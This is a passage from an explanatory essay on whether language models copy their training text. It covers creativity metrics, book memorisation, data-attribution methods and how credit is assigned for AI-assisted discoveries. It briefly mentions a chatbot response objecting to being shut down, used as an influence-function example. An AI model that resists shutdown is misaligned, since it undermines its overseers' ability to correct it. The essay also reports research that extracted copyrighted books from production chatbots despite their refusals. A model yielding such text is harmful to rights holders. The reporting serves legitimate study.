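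Whether any of this amounts to copying depends on how much people reuse phrases too. Lu and colleagues added up *L*-uniqueness for phrase lengths from 5 to 12 words because texts hardly differ outside that range. For most human and machine texts, *L*-uniqueness is close to zero at five words and close to one at twelve. This means that nearly every word a professional novelist or a model writes belongs to a five-word phrase that is already on the web, and very few belong to a twelve-word phrase that is. Between those lengths, the models reuse more phrases than professional writers do. If reusing five-word phrases made the web the author of a text, the web would also be the author of most new novels.

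People also differ from one another on this measure. Classic literature scored 21.6% higher than popular young adult fiction, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*. That second gap is slightly bigger than the one between poets and models, so a gap of that size doesn't show that the internet wrote the lower-scoring text. Lu and colleagues also deliberately chose accomplished writers, so the 66.2% doesn't show how a model compares with someone writing an email or a forum post about flat loaves.

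The main comparison used five models that are now several generations old: GPT-3, the original ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and OLMo Instruct. The researchers also tested GPT-4, but it was trained on newer web pages and private data missing from the older corpus, so using that corpus would have made its phrases seem more original than they were. They instead compared its phrases with text written by three other models, and human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. This measures how much GPT-4 sounded like other models, and only indirectly how much it took from the web.

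The same difficulty affects every recent commercial model, because outsiders can't search its training corpus. Studies of newer models therefore provide more evidence about how good the writing is than about how much of it was already online.

### New phrases and creative ones

The name "Creativity Index" suggests that unusual wording is creative. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They asked 26 professional writers to read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 that two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, had written from summaries of the same stories. The writers judged whether each of thousands of highlighted expressions made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The researchers then compared these 8,618 judgements with how rare each expression's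 wording was in the models' training data.

The odds that a writer would call an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of rarity in its wording. But in about 91% of the judgements on the rarest quarter of expressions, the writers did not find them creative. This is weaker evidence against using rarity to measure creativity than it seems, because the writers found only about 7% of all the expressions original. Stronger evidence may be that about a quarter of the creative expressions had wording more common than average, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only ordinary words. By contrast, GPT-5 wrote of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", which is new but made little sense in its story.

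Rarer wording made the two open models' expressions less likely to fit their context, but it made no difference for the human writers. A developer could therefore probably raise a model's Creativity Index by making its wording rarer, even if this made the writing worse.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared the Creativity Index with readers' ratings of newer writing. The study used 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a set of stories people posted on Reddit, and 100 stories by five recent models. Readers rated the stories without knowing who or what had written them. The correlation between a story's Creativity Index and its rating for creativity was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For ten related qualities, such as surprise and originality, the correlation was never above 0.11.

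The readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference small enough to be chance. In a small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, Saakyan and colleagues found that each model's odds of producing a creative expression were about half those of the human writers. The follow-up used only ten passages by the two models, so the true difference could be much larger or very slight. The choice of human writers may explain much of the disagreement, because the follow-up compared the models with the *New Yorker*, which is harder to match than the Reddit stories the readers rated.

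These objections are stronger against calling the index a measure of creativity than against using it to test for copying. The index is of little use for judging a creativity prize, but it can still help show whether a text repeats phrases from the web, because the quality of writing doesn't determine whether it was copied.

### Paraphrase and quality

A more serious problem is that a model can reproduce a passage's content in different words. If a cook rewrote somebody's explanation of gluten sentence by sentence, the two versions would share few long phrases. Lu and colleagues' paraphrase matching detects rewording only in short phrases.

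Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared whole passages by meaning in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. Their program turns a passage into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, as DJ Search does for single words, and finds the most similar passage in the model's entire pretraining corpus. It then divides the similarity score of that match by the typical score for human text the model wasn't trained on. A result of 1 means the output resembles the corpus about as closely as new human writing does, and a higher result means a closer resemblance.

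The researchers applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of very small models whose training data is public. The models drew on their corpus over longer stretches than phrase matching had indicated. But when they continued a human text of 1,000 tokens, SmolLM scored close to 1, meaning its output was about as novel as a person's, and SmolLM2's was only slightly less novel. Both stayed closer to the corpus when they had no text to continue. Correct answers to maths problems also stayed close to the corpus, because there are a limited number of ways to set out a simple calculation.

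The method has trouble separating novelty from error. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one version of SmolLM2 answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, which means the answer was very close to the corpus. Another version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51, so the more misleading answer looked more original. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, although the two disagree and the reference answer is that the gum passes through. The researchers also warn against using their scores to make claims about copyright or about where a particular text came from. Independent explanations of the same subject, such as yeast, will resemble each other in meaning.

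Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tried to deal with bad originality by measuring quality as well. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean of originality *o*, the share of a text's n-grams that don't appear in the model's training data, and quality *q*, which GPT-4o rated:

novelty = 2*oq* ÷ (*o* + *q*)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. Gibberish with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, and a perfect poem copied from the corpus gets 0. The researchers used the score to test open models on three tasks, each with 250 prompts: completing a story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with unlikely household objects.

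Answers from models with only pretraining were less novel than the reference answers, often because they were badly written rather than copied. On the practical problems, 52% of the five-word sequences in OLMo-7B's answers were absent from its training data, compared with 60% for the reference solutions. But its answers scored 0.46 for quality, about half the reference solutions' 0.91.

For poetry, about 71% of the five-word sequences written by the post-trained version of OLMo-7B were new, compared with 36% of those in the human lines, and the quality was almost the same. Part of the model's advantage may be artificial, since any human line that was already online would count as unoriginal.

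GPT-4o's ratings are another weak point. In Padmakumar and colleagues' own check, they correlated moderately with human ratings (0.53 to 0.62). But when Tutone and colleagues had a language model judge their stories, it gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity and rated the human ones lower, although human readers saw little difference. A score that depends on such a judge may overrate what models write.

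These studies also disagree about what post-training does. Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the Creativity Index of three models by 30.1% on average. The fall was only 8.9% when close paraphrases counted as matches, so much of the change seems to have been in wording. They suggest that the models had settled into a style that raters liked. But Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo-7B more original, and Davydov and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample requests and answers, also made outputs more novel.

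Padmakumar and colleagues think the choice of corpus may explain the difference. They searched the model's own training data, including the examples from post-training, while Lu and colleagues searched a general collection of web pages. A chatbot could well adopt phrases that are common across the web yet rare in its own training data, but nobody has shown that this happened. Until someone runs both comparisons on the same models, the 30.1% figure applies only to the three old models and one corpus tested.

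### Whole books inside a model

Searches of ordinary outputs can easily miss a novel that a model has memorised, because few users ask for its text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore started from the books. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 that spread through file-sharing networks and that several developers used for training. They picked half of the 200 at random, and the rest included famous books, obscure ones and books by writers who had sued Meta.

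The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens, so it is usually tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. They then calculated the share of the book's text that lay in such passages.

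They also checked that the method didn't find memorisation where there could be none. In a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached the threshold. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced parts of one such book, but only where the book quoted the Bible, a Barack Obama speech and other widely copied texts.

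Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given a few words of the first chapter, it reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter* in order. It had memorised 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta.

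The amount memorised depended as much on the model as on the book. Two models of similar size from other companies, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorised only 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*. Results varied even among three models whose training data included the same collection of books, Books3. With a stricter threshold of 1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 91% of *Harry Potter*, compared with 25% for Meta's earlier Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B, a smaller model.

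Both sides in a lawsuit can cite true numbers from these results and reach opposite conclusions. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, which makes memorisation look rare, but it had memorised far more of *1984*. It would also be wrong to treat *Harry Potter* as typical, since half of the titles weren't chosen at random and most of them yielded almost no memorised text.

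The figures are also minimums. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, the share they could recover rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. A low figure may mean that the model stored little, or that the test failed to extract what it stored.

Developers train the models behind commercial chatbots to refuse some requests, and often add filters as well. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. In their most successful runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They also recovered over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude. The last two are out of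 copyright in the United States.

Those percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may understate how much it had memorised. The researchers also mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four developers had finished collecting training data. All four models are now more than a year old, and the figures may not hold for their successors.

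Memorisation seems to favour famous texts, probably because the web contains so many copies and quotations of them. The largest models in the open-weight study had memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, regardless of which company made them, and both passages contain lines that people quote widely online. This is a problem for the idea of the internet as author, because J. K. Rowling can point to a model that contains her book, but someone who once explained gluten on a baking forum probably can't show that a model contains their post.

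### How long a match has to be

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, extraction and market substitution, which people often conflate. Memorisation means that the model has stored a text in some form. Extraction means that an output actually reproduces that text. Market substitution means that a reader could use the output instead of buying the book. Evidence of one does not automatically establish the next. For instance, Ahmed and colleagues extracted *Harry Potter* from Claude, but doing so cost about $120, far more than a paperback.

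Extraction is good evidence of memorisation only if the passage is long enough to rule out coincidence. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper gives "two cups on the table" as an example of a phrase that is too short, because a model could easily produce it without having seen it in any particular book. The prompt also must not contain the passage, since repeating the first line of *Harry Potter* after a user has typed it in shows only that a chatbot can follow instructions.

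Cooper applies these standards to the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The researchers gave the models detailed summaries of a book's passages and collected 100 outputs for each passage, roughly a hundred times as much text as the book. They counted a word of the book as covered if it was part of any five-word run that also appeared in any output. They removed five-word runs found in the summary, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from the summary's names and events.

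In 24 of the 243 results, the paper reported coverage of 20% to 51%, although no output reproduced more than 20 words in a row from its passage. It also described a comparison test as showing almost no extraction, even though the same measure gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*.

Cooper accepts that some outputs in that paper contained genuine extracts hundreds of words long, but objects to adding up fragments and calling the total a book. Cooper co-wrote both book studies and so has a stake in how people measure memorisation, but that doesn't weaken the point about short matches. The paper lacks a simple check, which is to run the same procedure on books the models can't have seen and measure how much "coverage" appears anyway.

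The same standard limits what we can conclude from the Creativity Index, which uses lengths of 5 to 12 words, all far below 37. A low score can show that a text is full of familiar phrases, but not that the model stored the pages where they appear. Both people and models rarely share even twelve-word runs with the web, so the matches in a typical output from Lu and colleagues' experiment were much shorter than the length at which researchers start to speak of memorisation.

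An editor who suspects that a paragraph was copied can search for the longest runs of words it shares with a source. A match of 40 or more words with one source deserves an explanation, unless it is a standard notice or a famous quotation, but a dozen five-word matches deserve very little attention. Finding no long match rules out word-for-word copying only from the searchable web. Detecting close paraphrase, or influence without copying, requires other methods.

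The replay claim is true of some models for particular famous books, and courts have begun to decide the legal consequences. For other output, a defender of the claim could argue that models recombine fragments too short or too altered to find, but new theorems are hard to explain that way.

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Professional writers scored 66.2% higher than older models on the Creativity Index (Lu and colleagues) | Common phrasing throughout the models' outputs, more than in accomplished writers' work. Since people reuse short phrases too, it is no proof that typical output is replay. |
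| Post-training lowered originality in one study (Lu and colleagues) and raised it in two others (Padmakumar and colleagues; Davydov and colleagues) | No general conclusion yet, because the studies used different models, corpora and measures. |
| Rare wording is a weak guide to what readers find creative (Saakyan and colleagues; Tutone and colleagues) | Caution about calling a text creative or derivative on the strength of its phrases. It has no direct bearing on copying. |
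| Small models stay close to the meaning of their training data over long passages in some tasks (Davydov and colleagues) | Some reuse that phrase matching misses, but no claim about the source of a particular text. |
| Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of a few books, while most models had memorised little of most books (Cooper and colleagues) | Heavy copying of some famous works, which varies greatly by book and by model. |
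| Three of four commercial models from 2025 reproduced most of one *Harry Potter* book (Ahmed and colleagues) | Heavy copying of a famous work in deliberate tests. It gives no estimate of how often ordinary users receive copied text. |

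## Tracing an output to the documents that shaped it

A text can shape an output without appearing in it. A forum post may have helped teach a model that kneading matters, even if the model's paragraph about bread shares no phrase with the post. Anyone who wants to credit writers for that help, as Lanier does, has to estimate how much particular training documents changed a particular output, which researchers call data attribution.

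### Agreeing with an output and causing it

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use the word "attribution" for two different things. Corroborative attribution finds documents that support an output. Contributive attribution finds training documents that led the model to produce it. In their example, a user asks for the diameter of the moon and the model answers "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer even if no model has trained on it. A page contributed to the answer only if it was in the training corpus and the answer depends on it to some degree.

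Most methods measure that dependence as a change in the penalty, −log *p*, for the answer the model gave. Worledge and colleagues suggest asking whether the meaning of the answer would change without a given page. The page contributed if the model would otherwise have said "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would have said "3,475,000 meters", which is the same distance as in its actual answer. This standard is closer to what most people mean by contributing, but the penalty is easier to work with because, unlike most answers, it can change by a tiny amount.

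### Retraining without a document

The most direct test of a document's contribution is to train the model again without it and see what changes. Suppose a simple model learns from 1,000 numbers and always predicts their average. If one of the numbers is 10 above the average, removing it lowers the prediction by 10/999, or about 0.01. Similarly, a typical page about yeast repeats what thousands of other pages explain, so a model trained without it would give almost the same probability to every word of the bread paragraph.

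Now suppose the model keeps a separate average for each subject, and one subject has only two numbers, one 10 above their average and the other 10 below. Removing the first moves the prediction for that subject by 10, a thousand times as much as before. A page that states a fact found on at most one other page can have this kind of influence.

Distinctive styles are an exception for a slightly different reason. A novelist may have hundreds of pages in the corpus, and removing one page would hardly affect an imitation of her. But she wrote all of them, so removing all her work could change the imitation a great deal. Credit depends much less on the size of the whole corpus than on how much text by other people could have taught the model the same thing.

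Retraining a language model is expensive, and testing every web document in the *Olmo 3* corpus by retraining the model without it would take more than three billion training runs. Two runs on the same text can also differ by chance, by an amount that may easily exceed the effect of one page. Researchers therefore retrain small models, or repeat short stretches of training, and use the results to check methods that need less computing.

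### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what retraining would do without actually retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, took the idea from statistics and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

- *θ* stands for the trained model's parameters, and *z* for the document in question.
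- *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the model's penalty on that document. Its gradient, ∇*L*, lists how much the penalty would rise or fall with a small change in each parameter, so it shows which way the document pushes the model.
- *f* is whatever someone wants to explain, such as the log-probability of the bread paragraph. ∇*f* lists how much *f* would change with each parameter, and the raised T means that the formula multiplies the lists together and adds up the results.
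- *H*, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average penalty over the whole corpus rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Where it rises steeply, the other documents hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, shrinks the document's push in those directions.

The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the penalty. The estimated effect of adding one more copy of the document to a corpus of *N* documents is the influence divided by *N*, and the sign is reversed for removing the document.

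The average of 1,000 numbers shows that the formula works in a simple case. Here *θ* is the prediction, and the penalty for a number *x* is ½(*x* − *θ*)². The total penalty is smallest when *θ* is the average. For a number 10 above the average, ∇*L* is −10. Both *H* and ∇*f* are 1, so the influence is 10. Removing that number should therefore change the prediction by −10/1,000, or −0.01, and the true change is −0.01001.

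For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation that treats each layer of the model separately. Their method still requires calculating a gradient for every training document. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate that ranking a whole pretraining corpus for a single question takes about as much computing as pretraining did. They searched a sample of 5 million documents instead.

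Retraining the model was too expensive, so Grosse and colleagues tested the accuracy of their estimates against a substitute. They gave a document slightly more weight and adjusted the trained model to match, keeping its parameters and its predictions on other text close to the originals. On a language model with 810 million parameters, their estimates matched the substitute about as well as those from a much slower, established method. They left open how well the substitute reflects real training.

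In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported poor results in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and changes in a model's parameters that can occur without a matching change in its behaviour. The last problem is the most serious for anyone assigning credit, because better computing wouldn't fix it.

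Tests that retrain the model give mixed results. Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, then trained it again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 512 short sequences of text, then repeated the training 50 times for each model, leaving out a different sequence each time. On GPT-2, the smallest, predictions from one method that accounts for each training step had a correlation of 0.845 with the actual effects. But GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, and the training lasted 16 steps.

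*STRIDE* (2026) used a harder test, with models of up to 1.38 billion parameters and 256 subsets of their pretraining text. An existing method called RDS had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the measured effects at every model size, so a developer that used it to decide how much to pay writers would have been paying them almost at random. The paper's own method did better than earlier ones and took 9.9 hours on the largest model.

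### Cheaper approximations

A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so storing one for each document would take far more space than the corpus itself. *TRAK* (2023), by Sung Min Park and colleagues, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. This nearly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another. A developer can calculate the lists once, store them, and compare them with the compressed gradient for any later output.

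To test the method on language, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model mT5 on short encyclopedia abstracts. They picked facts that the model got right only after this training, and checked whether their method could find the abstracts that stated them. This is a reasonable first test, but it checks a claim about causes by looking for texts that state the same fact. If a model learned a fact partly from texts that never state it, a method that correctly found those texts would score lower.

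Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that the text that influences a model's answer often doesn't state the answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind and built a method, TrackStar, that could search its entire corpus of 160 billion tokens. In a test with 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, a standard keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding sentences that affected the model. Many of the influential passages in the full corpus supported an answer indirectly, for instance by making a name more familiar.

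To measure those effects, Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one more step of training on each text and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose. This takes little compute, but it measures only what the text would add now, so a page the model already learned from might add nothing.

Chang and colleagues also show that a tracing method can do much worse when it has more text to search. Their version of TRAK scored 0.401 at picking out the right sentences from among 300 wrong ones, on a scale where 1 means that a right sentence always ranks first. Among all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. They traced most of the drop to technical choices that TrackStar avoids.

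### Matching text against a whole corpus

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI that doesn't use gradients. A user of one of the institute's open models can press a button to see which phrases in an answer also appear in the training data, with links to the documents. For the largest of these models, with 32 billion parameters, the tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including those from post-training.

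The search is fast because the institute has sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary, so the program can find a phrase in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the list where it could be. The program looks for the longest match starting at each token of the answer and discards any that lie inside longer ones. From the rest, it keeps the longest matches with the least common words, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many important words they share with the question and answer. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds on an ordinary server without graphics chips, though the index fills 40 terabytes of disk.

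Liu, Blanton and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the tool's results for 98 conversations, and it rated 63% of the top documents relevant. They did not test whether the documents had influenced the answers, and they warn against treating the matches as causes, or even as citations that support the answer. In one of their examples, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found that phrase in a fan's story about Hobbits. A payment scheme based on matches might pay the fan and not Tolkien's estate, even though the user had asked for Tolkien's style.

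Exact matching also fails once someone changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of an exact-matching tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. This happened because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many programs share.

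The table shows how far each approach had got by late 2026.

| Work | Largest model | Text searched | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (Grosse and colleagues) | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million sequences for most experiments | Against a substitute for retraining, on a model with 810 million parameters |
| Influence functions (Ruis and colleagues) | 35 billion | 5 million documents | By removing documents and retraining a fine-tuned 7-billion model |
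| TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) | 8 billion | The whole corpus of 160 billion tokens | With one extra step of training |
| Several gradient methods (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) | 110 billion | 512 sequences | Against retraining on models up to 7 billion; only speed and memory above that |
| OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues) | 32 billion | The whole corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens | By rating relevance, with no test of influence |

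Attribution software now runs on a model with 110 billion parameters, but only with a tiny amount of text, and none of these groups compared its estimates with the results of retraining a model larger than 7 billion parameters. The 110 billion figure is therefore not evidence that anyone can trace a chatbot's answer to its sources.

### What large models draw on

The studies of larger models mostly support what the averaging example suggests. Grosse and colleagues score each text's influence on a response. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the text to the training data would make the whole response about 2.7 times as likely. In the eight cases they plotted for their largest model, no text reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They conclude that the model had learned to produce these responses from a great many texts together.

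Influence is very uneven. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. In a search through millions of sequences, that 1% is still tens of thousands of texts. This may be enough to say that some kinds of writing mattered much more than others, but it is hardly enough to identify co-authors.

Larger models also drew on texts with a less obvious connection to the output. Grosse and colleagues looked at a response in which a chatbot objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, does not want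 its crew to leave. The novelist contributed something closer to a theme than to a sentence, and copyright doesn't protect themes.

They also found that a text had much influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. This should worry anyone who hopes to turn influence scores into payments. For a question about who the first US president was, a page stating "the first president was George Washington" could count for far more than one stating "George Washington was the first president", even though both give the same fact.

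Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple maths problems, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths problems, it almost never did, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The same documents tended to help with different problems of the same type, and many of them showed a method, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope. A textbook writer who explained slopes clearly may have helped with thousands of answers without being the main influence on any of them.

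The evidence on facts is mixed. Chang and colleagues found that influential texts were more likely to state the fact as models grew, but in the study by Ruis and colleagues, the figure fell from 55% for the smaller model to 30% for the larger one. The two studies covered different ranges of model size. Ruis and colleagues also gave their two models partly different questions and searched only a sample of the training data, which could easily have missed an influential page. It seems safe to conclude that models depend more on particular documents for facts than for methods, but not that this dependence shrinks as models grow.

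Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. traced influence only to pretraining text, so their results leave out the people who wrote sample answers and rated drafts.

### Copies, closed corpora and rival rankings

Methods that score one document at a time handle duplicated facts badly. If 200 sites state that yeast gives off carbon dioxide, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero, even though removing all 200 might leave the model unable to state the fact. Someone could measure the influence of the whole group and then divide the credit, perhaps with Shapley values, a method from game theory that some payment schemes use. But influence scores don't show who wrote something first. When a developer removes duplicates before training, as the *Olmo 3* team did, the surviving copy may well be an unauthorized repost.

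A more basic problem is that commercial developers keep their training text secret. Every method in the table requires that text, and all but OLMoTrace also require the model's parameters. A writer who suspects that a commercial chatbot learned from her work can try to make it repeat a passage, but if it learned from her work without memorizing it, she can't measure how much. Only the developer could, and it may have to pay if the influence is large.

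Even with full access, the result depends on the method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate programs that compare meaning, and shared words. They gave a simple program one method's scores for two documents and had it predict which document another method would rank higher. Its accuracy reliably exceeded 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it seldom exceeded 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

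The methods measure different things, and Schoenegger and Roth did not test which was most accurate, so their different results don't show that all of them are wrong. But a writer and a developer could each hire an expert, use a respectable method and get different lists. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that suits their claim. A court or prize committee should probably ask both sides to name their method before either side sees any results.

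Some developers now train models on large amounts of AI-written text, which adds another step to the search. If an answer depends on a synthetic text, a perfect attribution method would point to the model that wrote it, and somebody would then have to repeat the search on that model's training data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that using synthetic text must still create an obligation to the original writers. Otherwise a developer could escape that obligation by having one model rewrite people's work and training the next model on the result.

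### Negotiating what attribution is for

Researchers often build these methods for purposes other than credit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), for instance, argues that a method should be judged by whether it helps developers make decisions about pretraining, and that its distinctive use is explanation. A developer can learn from a ranking that is too rough to be a good basis for paying people. Worledge and colleagues note that a method used for payment should give the same result each time anyone runs it, and that one used for credit should find everyone who contributed.

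Wührl and colleagues therefore propose that the people affected first agree on what attribution should achieve in a particular use, and then choose the technique. They think it is a mistake to look for one correct method. An academic may happily let a chatbot use her papers for free if it cites them, while a novelist may want money. Readers checking a fact may prefer a short, free answer, but the journalist who found it would like the chatbot to quote her and share its revenue.

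The framework has three steps. The first is to identify the use and everyone with a stake in it, including creators, publishers, online platforms, AI companies and users. These groups then negotiate the outcome they want. Finally, they settle what deserves a credit (such as a claim, a plot or a style), what counts as a connection to a source, and which sources to show first.

Wührl and colleagues offer three options for the connection between source and output. The parties can require that the output resembles the source, that the source influenced the model, or only that the developer used the source at some point. The last option is the easiest if developers cooperate, because it needs only an honest list of what went into the model, not an estimate of influence. It may be the only realistic form of credit for the forum baker, who would appear on a very long public list.

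The rules for choosing which sources to show deal with some of the problems above. The system gives no credit for common knowledge. Among similar sources, it ranks the oldest first, because otherwise people would copy one another's pages to get the credit. This rule will be hard to apply to web pages, which often have no reliable date. A source also ranks higher if the output uses its material in a similar context, as when a plot twist turns up in a similar story. If too many candidates remain, the system picks at random.

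A negotiated answer can still be unfair. Wührl and colleagues accept that results may reflect who has the most power, and that some groups won't take part in the negotiation. They compare the process to the long struggle over labour rights, in which workers gained bargaining power by organising.

The main example is a deal between the AI company ProRata and an organisation that represents 99% of the Danish news industry. ProRata's service answers questions from news articles, and publishers control which ones it may use. The terms are not public, but ProRata offers partners half of its revenue, according to its website. When a user asks a question, the service looks up articles and gives them to the model with the question, so ProRata knows which articles the model received without estimating. This makes the deal workable, but the deal leaves out the writers whose text trained the underlying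 model, and individual journalists depend on their publishers to pass on a share.

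## Giving credit for discoveries made with AI

A new proof is the hardest case for the replay claim, because the model has no earlier text to repeat. In September 2026 an AI system at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. The system did use known techniques, and a defender of the replay claim can say that it recombined them. But every mathematician uses known techniques, so this argument doesn't help decide whose names belong on a particular theorem.

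### Five contributions to look for

An editor or prize committee can look for five contributions to a discovery made with AI.

1. Published work comes first. Specialists can usually identify which papers supplied the strategy and what was still missing, whether or not the developer cooperates.
2. Unpublished work may have reached the model, or the people running it, through drafts typed into a chatbot, through training on users' conversations, or through gossip. The evidence lies in dates, data settings and logs, and the developer holds most of it.
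3. People guide a model when they choose the problem, suggest an approach or pass results from one attempt to the next. A committee needs all the prompts to judge this, since a single prompt may leave out most of the guidance.
4. The model's own steps are whatever the result contains that was in no paper, draft or prompt.
5. Somebody paid for the computing. The amount is worth asking about because it affects who else could have done the work, but a university doesn't discover a comet by paying for the telescope.

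The model's steps come fourth because anyone who starts with them will credit the model with every idea whose source they haven't looked for yet.

### The published strategy for Navier–Stokes

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous matter instead of separate molecules. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. A and B state that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down, with or without a smooth external force.

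According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out when they wrote the problem down because they assumed it made no difference to whether a fluid blows up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how two mathematicians in Spain took the force seriously. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that needed no computer, while most people working on the problem relied on computer-assisted proofs. By 2023, he and his former adviser, Diego Córdoba, had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They built the flow from an infinite cascade of layers.

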